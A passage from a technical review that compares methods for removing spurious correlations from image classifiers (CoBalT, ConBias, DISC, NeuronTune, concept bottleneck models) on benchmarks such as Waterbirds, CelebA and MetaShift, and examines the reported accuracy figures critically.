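Arefin and colleagues tried three rules for deciding when to stop training. The first two in the table need no group labels, because the inferred groups are combinations of a class and a discovered concept.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 ± 0.3 | 47.7 ± 2.1 |
| CoBalT, stopped by average accuracy | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 81.1 ± 2.7 |
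| CoBalT, stopped by worst inferred group | 89.0 ± 1.6 | 89.2 ± 1.2 |
| CoBalT, stopped by worst labelled group | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 88.0 ± 2.5 |

On CelebA, the inferred groups worked about as well as the labelled ones. This is a practical advantage over Just Train Twice, whose accuracy on this dataset falls from 81.5% to 40.6% without group labels for choosing a model.

Balancing everything should help most when a dataset has several shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars to test this case. A classifier has to tell urban cars from country cars, and each car appears with a background and a second object, such as a fireplug or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. If they vary independently, only 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25%) have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

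Correcting one shortcut on UrbanCars can strengthen the other. When Just Train Twice collected its misclassified images after one pass through the data, accuracy dropped by 8.1 points for cars with an unusual background and 13.3 points for cars with an unusual object. When it collected them after two passes, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

Two versions of CoBalT reached 80.0% and 76.8% on the worst group, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training and 75.2% for Group DRO, which uses group labels. Arefin and colleagues also report a lead of three points over SPARE, which they list at 76.9%. That figure is doubtful, because Yang and colleagues calculate worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by subtracting the largest drop from the accuracy on typical pictures. For SPARE they report 96.6% and a largest drop of 8.9 points, which would give 87.7%. One of these numbers must be wrong, and if it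 is the 76.9%, SPARE did better than CoBalT.

CoBalT assumes that different concepts occupy different regions of an image. This holds for a cow beside a car, but the colour and shape of a handwritten digit share the same pixels. On a set of coloured digits where 99.5% of each class has one colour, CoBalT scored between 73.5% and 79.0% on the worst group, while SPARE scored 83.0%. Ordinary training scored 0%, so CoBalT can still help when concepts overlap. Arefin and colleagues only hypothesise that the overlap explains CoBalT's smaller advantage there and on CelebA.

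CoBalT improved accuracy only slightly on ordinary photographs with swapped backgrounds, even though a background always occupies its own region. On ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, it raised accuracy on pictures with a random new background from 79.2% to 80.3%.

If the shortcut lies outside the object, cutting out the object may be simpler than balancing. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a segmentation model to outline everything in a picture, places each object on a grey background, and passes the crops to CLIP without retraining. The difficulty is choosing the right crop. Using the true label to choose it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%. When the choice relied instead on the confidence scores of five versions of CLIP, worst-group accuracy reached only 86.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell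 from 91.9% to 88.6%. The method also can't remove a shortcut that is part of the object, such as a person's gender in CelebA.

### A graph of what appears together

ConBias starts from a list of the concepts in each training image, which Chakraborty and colleagues take from existing annotations or captions. It builds a graph with a node for every class and every concept. The weight of the line between two nodes is the number of images that contain both:

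$$w_{ij}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\,i\text{ and }j\text{ both appear in image }n\,\big].$$

For Waterbirds, 64 concepts and two classes give a graph with 66 nodes and 865 lines.

Counts of single concepts can miss an imbalance in combinations, such as a beach together with an ocean. ConBias therefore also uses cliques, sets of nodes that are all connected to each other. For each set of concepts, it counts the images of each class that contain the whole set, then generates enough images for the other classes to match the class with the most. Chakraborty and colleagues limit clique size to four because the number of possible cliques grows exponentially.

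The order in which ConBias balances combinations of concepts affects the final counts. Suppose that 300 waterbirds and 40 landbirds appear with an ocean, and that 100 of those waterbirds and 10 of those landbirds also appear with a beach. ConBias starts with the larger combination and adds 90 landbirds with both a beach and an ocean. This brings the number of landbirds with an ocean to 130, so it then adds 170 more to reach 300. If it had started with the ocean alone, it would have added 260 landbirds and then another 90 for the pair, giving 390 landbirds with an ocean and only 300 waterbirds.

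To make an image, ConBias gives Stable Diffusion a prompt such as "a photo of beach and ocean" and uses CLIP to discard results that don't match it. It then cuts a bird of the required class out of a training picture, using an outline supplied with the dataset, and pastes it onto the new background, so the label stays correct. Waterbirds images are also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the new images probably resemble the test images more closely than they would if the dataset contained ordinary photographs.

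ConBias also balances genuine features. Its Waterbirds list includes "duck", "seagull", "pelican" and "beak", and nothing in the procedure exempts them, though a person reading the list could quickly remove them. If captions mentioned ducks much more often for waterbirds than for landbirds, ConBias would generate images of landbirds with ducks, which could include a sparrow pasted over a picture of a duck and labelled "landbird".

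The definition also covers only combinations that occur at least once in every class. In MetaShift, "bed" would drop out of the comparison, because no training image shows a dog with a bed. The published pseudocode doesn't state this restriction, so an implementation that follows it might include such combinations anyway.

### What the generated images gained

Chakraborty and colleagues compared ConBias with three other ways of adding variety. RandAug randomly distorts the training images, CutMix pastes pieces of one image into another, and ALIA has a language model write descriptions of new settings for an image generator. The table gives accuracy on test pictures that go against the usual correlations. In the third dataset, COCO-GB, the classes are "man" and "woman", and most everyday objects appear more often with men.

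| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | COCO-GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.9 ± 0.8 | 40.5 ± 0.8 | 51.9 ± 0.7 |
| RandAug | 60.2 ± 0.7 | 46.1 ± 0.9 | 50.2 ± 0.6 |
| CutMix | 45.6 ± 0.7 | 39.3 ± 0.9 | 51.2 ± 0.6 |
| ALIA | 48.2 ± 1.0 | 42.5 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 0.6 |
| ConBias | 69.3 ± 0.8 | 52.9 ± 0.7 | 51.4 ± 0.4 |

The gains on Waterbirds and UrbanCars are clear, but on Waterbirds RandAug gained 15.3 points without using concepts, compared with 24.4 for ConBias. Part of ConBias's advantage comes from the pasting. When ConBias used the same image editor as ALIA, its accuracy was 60.5%, well above ALIA's but about the same as RandAug's.

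The Waterbirds figure averages the two rare groups, so worst-group accuracy is at most 69.3%. That is far below CoBalT's results, but ordinary training also did much worse in these experiments, and the two papers contain no direct comparison.

On COCO-GB, ConBias made no difference at first. To match ALIA, Chakraborty and colleagues had added only 260 images to a training set of 32,582, which can't have changed the proportions much. Accuracy rose as they added more, up to about 1,000 images, and then declined. They suspect that large numbers of synthetic images make the training data less like real photographs. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) also questions the image quality and scalability of augmentation guided by concept graphs. Full balance can take many images. Equalising the two backgrounds in Waterbirds would take 3,442 new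 waterbirds on land and 873 new landbirds on water, nearly doubling the training set.

The evidence for using combinations is weaker than the evidence for adding images. On UrbanCars, accuracy on the unusual pictures was 53.2% with combinations, 51.3% with images that corrected each shortcut separately, and 51.9% with images that corrected only the background. When both the background and the object were unusual, accuracy dropped by 41.4 points with the full method and 38.0 points with the background images alone. Chakraborty and colleagues credit the full method with the smallest drop, but in their own figures the drop was smaller with the background images alone.

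Later papers also generate images for scarce combinations. *SAGE* (2026) does so for under-represented groups in Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) describes DecoupleGen, which targets objects that usually appear with a particular companion. A classifier trained with 18,000 DecoupleGen images had a mean average precision of 27.2% on objects without their companion, compared with 24.1% for standard training and 25.6% for the best rival generator. Plain text-to-image generation scored 23.9%, so extra pictures of an object didn't help on their own. Removing the training images with the companion gave a higher score, 28.1%, but lowered precision on objects with their companion from 64.8% to 60.1%.

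### Learning what was wrong

ConBias gives a developer a readable list, with entries such as "grass" or "beach and ocean" and the number of images of each class in which they appear. When Chakraborty and colleagues applied it to vehicles in ImageNet, they found that "prison" appeared mostly with ambulances and "tram" with cabs. ConBias counts concepts in the dataset without using a classifier, so a classifier trained on those images might ignore prisons. The list also omits any concept missing from the annotations.

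CoBalT gives the developer numbered clusters of images and maps of the region that each slot covers. Arefin and colleagues could recognise one Waterbirds cluster as trees and bamboo and another as water. But CoBalT does not measure how much an ordinary classifier relied on either one, so it can produce a better classifier without identifying the fault in the old one. DISC and Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations do examine a classifier, and although their rankings contain errors, they give the developer a specific concept to test.

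Imbalance in the data can also suggest the wrong culprit. Rubinstein and colleagues examined a set of animal photographs on which CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate when the animals were in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on dirt. Covering the surroundings with grey reduced the difference to 8.5 points, so more than half of it probably has other causes, such as harder poses or poorer photographs. Balancing the backgrounds wouldn't fix those mistakes.

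Even when a method discovers and names concepts, someone still has to choose among them. The concept generator in *S²COPE* described the coloured patches in skin images as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without having been told about them. But the researchers used labels showing which images contained patches to decide which of its concepts to filter out.

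## How much the worst group gains, and from what

Naming a concept requires a bank, a way of scoring its entries and sometimes a person's judgement, so the results should be compared with those of methods that need less. In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared DISC with twelve alternatives, including ordinary training. The table shows seven of them, with AUROC for ISIC and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets. The figures after ± give the spread over three runs.

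| Method | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1 ± 4.8 | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 36.4 ± 0.7 |
| Ordinary training with augmentation | 65.7 ± 3.3 | 76.4 ± 2.0 | 35.7 ± 0.3 | 38.9 ± 1.5 |
| Extra weight for minority groups | 60.5 ± 3.8 | 76.2 ± 1.4 | 30.7 ± 1.5 | 39.2 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 64.7 ± 2.1 | 75.6 ± 3.1 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 45.5 ± 3.6 |
| LISA | 59.8 ± 2.3 | 88.5 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 0.7 | 38.0 ± 1.3 |
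| Just Train Twice | 64.6 ± 2.3 | 86.7 ± 1.5 | 33.4 ± 0.9 | 33.8 ± 0.0 |
| Group DRO | 66.0 ± 3.8 | 90.6 ± 1.1 | 30.8 ± 0.8 | 36.4 ± 0.9 |
| DISC | 73.5 ± 1.4 | 88.7 ± 0.4 | 36.1 ± 1.8 | 55.1 ± 2.3 |

LISA blends selected pairs of training images. DISC has the highest score on every dataset except Waterbirds, but some of its leads mean much less than others.

### What DISC's leads are worth

On FMoW, DISC leads plain augmentation by only 0.4 points, while its results vary by 1.8 points between runs. Wu and colleagues write that DISC has the best average accuracy on this dataset, but their table gives 53.9% for DISC and 55.5% for augmentation.

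On Waterbirds, DISC is 1.9 points behind Group DRO and level with LISA. Wu and colleagues suggest that their concept images don't exactly match the backgrounds, although the bank includes concepts named after them. DISC also gave minority groups extra weight here, which required group labels. Ordinary training with such weights achieves half of DISC's 25.0-point gain.

Wu and colleagues put DISC's lead over Just Train Twice at 2.7 points in their text, but their table shows 2.0. Both figures are smaller than the 2.9-point difference between two reported scores for Just Train Twice. It scores 86.7% in their table and 83.8% in the one from Arefin and colleagues, on the same dataset and with the same architecture, ResNet-50.

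The 7.5-point lead over Group DRO on MetaShift looks more solid, but three runs are too few to measure it precisely. If the spreads are standard deviations and the results are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −1 to 16 points.

On MetaShift, DISC and ordinary training with augmentation have the same average accuracy, 75.5%, on a test set of 201 cats and 259 dogs. If dogs are the weaker class for both networks, the augmented network classifies about 170 dogs and 177 cats correctly. DISC classifies about 190 dogs and 157 cats correctly, which is about 20 more dogs and 20 fewer cats.

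Removing a shortcut could have this effect. Every test picture shows a shelf, so a network that uses indoor scenes as evidence for "cat" adds roughly the same amount to every picture's cat score. Without that evidence, it labels fewer dogs as cats but also fails to recognize more cats. Raising the threshold for "cat" could produce a similar result without a concept bank. Testing on pictures of each animal both indoors and outdoors would help to tell the two explanations apart.

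On ISIC, DISC scores 55.1%, which is 9.6 points more than IRM, the next best method. This is still close to the 50% expected from guessing, a score that none of the twelve alternatives reaches. The test images reverse the training correlations, so the rise from 36.4% is good evidence that DISC relies less on the artefacts, but poor evidence that it can recognise a melanoma. The comparison with Group DRO is also less informative here, because Wu and colleagues defined its groups by the presence of hair, which is only one of the seven artefacts.

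### Choosing a network with group labels

Training produces a different network after each pass through the data and for each choice of settings. Researchers choose among these networks by their performance on validation images. If those images have group labels, researchers can choose the network with the highest worst-group accuracy, even if training used no group labels.

The effect can be enormous. Arefin and colleagues list these results for CelebA:

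| Method | Worst group, chosen with group labels | Worst group, chosen without | Average, with labels | Average, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 81.5% | 40.6% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% | 85.1% | 85.1% |

Without group labels, both methods do worse on the worst group than ordinary training, which scores 47.7%. Arefin and colleagues took the results without group labels from an earlier paper, so other details of the experiments may differ too.

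Choosing well without labels is hard because average accuracy barely changes when accuracy on blond men falls. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training images. If they make up the same share of the validation images, a 40.9-point fall in accuracy on them lowers the average by only 0.35 points.

The higher figures are valid for a developer who has labelled validation images. But these methods are usually meant for developers who don't know what the spurious attribute is, and the figures are misleading for them. Published tables don't always make the distinction. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) and *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both list 81.1% for Just Train Twice on CelebA, but the first marks it as using group labels for validation and the second marks it as using none.

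A validation set balanced across backgrounds can also reveal that a classifier relies on the background, even without group labels. The Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. A classifier that uses only the background gets 600 of these 1,199 images right, or 50%, so its average accuracy is enough to reveal the problem. This probably explains why CoBalT did equally well on Waterbirds whether Arefin and colleagues used average accuracy or labelled groups to decide when to stop training, but lost about seven points on CelebA when they used the average. However, balancing the Waterbirds validation set required knowing the spurious attribute.

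The MetaShift validation images have a similar advantage. They show 34 cats and 47 dogs, all with shelves, as in the test images. A developer preparing a classifier for unknown conditions wouldn't have such images. The set is also small, so a single dog changes the measured accuracy on dogs by 2.1 points.

### Methods that name no concept

The simplest alternative, retraining the last layer on held-out images, depends on those images being better balanced than the training set. When Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, retraining the last layer at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio.

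A variant called automatic feature reweighting improves the balance without identifying the groups. It weights each held-out image in proportion to

$$e^{-\gamma\hat p},$$

where p̂ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct class. The researchers also adjust the weights for class size. With γ = 4, an image with a probability of 0.1 counts 24.5 times as much as one with a probability of 0.9. Images that contradict a shortcut tend to have low probabilities, so they gain weight.

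NeuronTune, the method of Zheng and colleagues, looks for suspicious entries in the network's internal representation. For each entry i and class y, it compares two medians:

$$\delta_i^y=\text{median over misclassified images}-\text{median over correctly classified images}.$$

Suppose an entry responds to land. The waterbirds that the network misclassifies are mostly on land, so the entry's median value might be 0.9 for them and 0.2 for correctly classified waterbirds, giving δ = 0.7. An entry for webbed feet might have medians of 0.4 and 0.8, giving δ = −0.4. NeuronTune sets an entry to zero if its δ is positive for any class, then retrains the last layer.

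The entries have to be removed completely. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 87.3% when Zheng and colleagues set them to zero, 71.5% when they multiplied them by 0.2, and 73.0% when they left them unchanged. A last layer can undo a multiplication by 0.2 by making the corresponding weight five times larger.

Li and colleagues instead compute the average representation of each class and flag any image that lies closer to another class's average than to its own. Suppose a representation has two numbers, the first +2 for water and −2 for land, and the second +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. If 95% of each kind of bird is in its usual habitat, the class averages are (1.8, 1) for waterbirds and (−1.8, −1) for landbirds. A waterbird on land, at (−2, 1), has a squared distance of 14.44 from the waterbird average and 4.04 from the landbird average, so the method flags it.

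The method then gives the flagged and unflagged waterbirds equal weight, which moves their average to (0, 1). It learns to rescale each number so that all waterbirds move close to this point, which shrinks the first number and preserves the second. Finally, it retrains the last layer on equal draws from the two sets. If the background were only +1 or −1, the waterbird on land would stay closer to the waterbird average than to the landbird average (3.61 against 4.01), and the method would not flag it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker biases may be a problem.

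Waterbirds is the only dataset with results for both DISC and these newer methods. All the figures below are for ResNet-50 on the standard version of the dataset. DISC is the only method in the table that names concepts.

| Method | Group labels | Learns from validation images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | Training and validation | No | 88.7 ± 0.4 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | No | 90.6 ± 1.1 |
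| Last-layer retraining, balanced training images | Training and validation | No | 90.4 ± 1.5 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Validation | No | 90.4 ± 1.1 |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced validation images | Validation | Yes | 92.4 ± 0.9 |
| Li and colleagues | None | Yes | 91.1 ± 0.6 |
| NeuronTune | None | Yes | 92.2 ± 0.3 |
| NeuronTune, entries chosen on training images | None | No | 78.0 ± 2.3 |

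The figures for last-layer retraining and reweighting come from tables in Arefin et al. and Zheng et al., because Hill et al. plot their worst-group results instead of listing them. The entry for DISC's labels follows Arefin et al.'s classification.

The fairest comparison is among the first three rows, where the methods have the same kinds of labels. Group DRO and last-layer retraining do at least as well as DISC, and last-layer retraining is much simpler.

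The two methods without group labels score higher still, but they learn from the validation images, which have balanced backgrounds. NeuronTune's result fell by 14.2 points when Zheng and colleagues chose the entries on the training images instead. Balance can't fully explain the drop, because the same change lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.1% to 58.5% on CelebA, where the validation images aren't rebalanced. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a network may have memorised its training images, and if it makes few mistakes on them, there is little to compare.

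DISC improves on ordinary training by 25.0 points and NeuronTune by 19.6. The difference reflects DISC's lower baseline and the extra weight for minority groups, so it isn't evidence that DISC is a better remedy.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, SupER, which requires naming the object the classifier should look at but not what it should ignore. The name is a word for what the classes have in common, such as "bird". CLIP marks the regions of each picture that match the word. The network learns to split its representation into one part that draws on those regions and another that draws on the rest, and it uses only the first part to classify new pictures.

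SupER can in principle handle a training set in which every waterbird is on water, because the word "bird" specifies that the task is to classify birds, not backgrounds. Its reported advantages are clearest when the test contains groups missing from training or when the spurious correlation is especially strong. A shortcut on the bird itself would be harder to exclude, since CLIP marks the whole bird as relevant. SupER therefore also encourages the network to rely on many features of the object.

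### Concept models built without the spurious concepts

Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, do name concepts, and they report a better result than DISC on MetaShift. They remove suspicious concepts from a concept bottleneck model before training it:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists visual features of each class, such as "floppy ears".
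2. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describes every training picture, and GPT-3 extracts keywords from the descriptions.
3. A filter finds the keywords that correlate strongly with a class and removes features with similar meanings.
4. LLaVA answers yes or no for each remaining feature in each picture.
5. A ResNet-50 learns to predict those answers, and a small network predicts the class from them.

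On MetaShift, the filter found the known spurious concepts "bed", "couch", "bike" and "benches". It removed "leash", "cat bed" and "cat toy" from the list of features. The final list still contained "litter box", "scratching post" and "person", so the model still had some contextual features.

This model scored 78.0% on the worst group, compared with 73.5% for DISC. Kim and colleagues copied the DISC figure from the original paper and give no error bars for their own. They report annotating 1,105 MetaShift images, while Wu and colleagues' training set has 1,123, so the data may differ slightly. They also used worst-group accuracy on the validation images to choose when to stop training.

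Their own model provides a more useful comparison, because it still scored 75.2% when they set the filter to remove nothing. Removing the suspicious concepts therefore added 2.8 points, or about seven dogs. Most of the improvement over ordinary training, which scored 62.1%, didn't depend on removing concepts. It probably comes from LLaVA's answers, which give the ResNet information about ears, snouts and paws that neither ordinary training nor DISC had.

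On Waterbirds the model scored 83.2%, below the 88.7% for DISC, which Kim and colleagues left out of that comparison. They also built several models from the same 112 attributes of birds, none of which describes a background:

| Source of the concept scores | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP (Post-hoc CBM) | 31.6% |
| LLaVA's yes-or-no answers | 80.8% |
| Human annotations | 85.0% |

All three models use the same concept names, so the large differences must come from how the models measure the concepts. Kim and colleagues trained another classifier to predict the background from the concept scores alone. It was right 72.8% of the time with CLIP's scores and 53.0% with those of the model trained on human annotations, where chance is 50%. CLIP's scores for parts of a bird therefore contain information about the background, which can't be seen from the concept names.

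LLaVA recognised 92% of the attributes that were present, but only about a fifth of its "yes" answers were correct. Even so, asking about attributes worked better than asking for the class. When Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA directly whether a bird was a waterbird or a landbird, it correctly classified only 4% of the landbirds on water.

### Finding the feature and naming it

Finding the right feature improves accuracy. NeuronTune scored 92.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 82.7% for retraining the last layer with balanced classes and no suppressed entries. When Li and colleagues replaced the images in their two sets with random ones, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.1% to 74.0%. Choosing concepts by score instead of at random also helped DISC, especially on MetaShift.

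On Waterbirds, naming the spurious feature does not appear to improve accuracy. NeuronTune and the method of Li and colleagues find the feature without naming it, and CoBalT, which balances unnamed concepts, also reached 90.6%. The best evidence for naming on this dataset is CBDebug's lead over Just Train Twice with PIP-Net, but that comparison covers only one kind of model, and both results are well below those of the best methods that name nothing.

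Naming the spurious concept is more likely to improve accuracy when the training set lacks certain examples, such as dogs with beds in MetaShift, because reweighting can't supply them. DISC's lead on MetaShift fits this explanation. NeuronTune and the method of Li and colleagues have no results on that dataset, so nobody has tested whether they would do worse than DISC there.

Naming the spurious concepts also takes more computation. DISC retrains the whole network and keeps refitting its concept vectors, while the method of Li and colleagues takes a few seconds once an ordinary network has processed the images. For a developer who only wants a higher score on a dataset like Waterbirds, retraining the last layer is the better first choice.

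A developer who uses NeuronTune gives up an explanation. The method returns numbered entries, and someone has to inspect the images that activate each one to learn whether NeuronTune removed land, beaks or a mixture of both. DISC's list for landbirds, by contrast, starts with "bamboo" and "forest", which a developer can check against the photographs in a few minutes.
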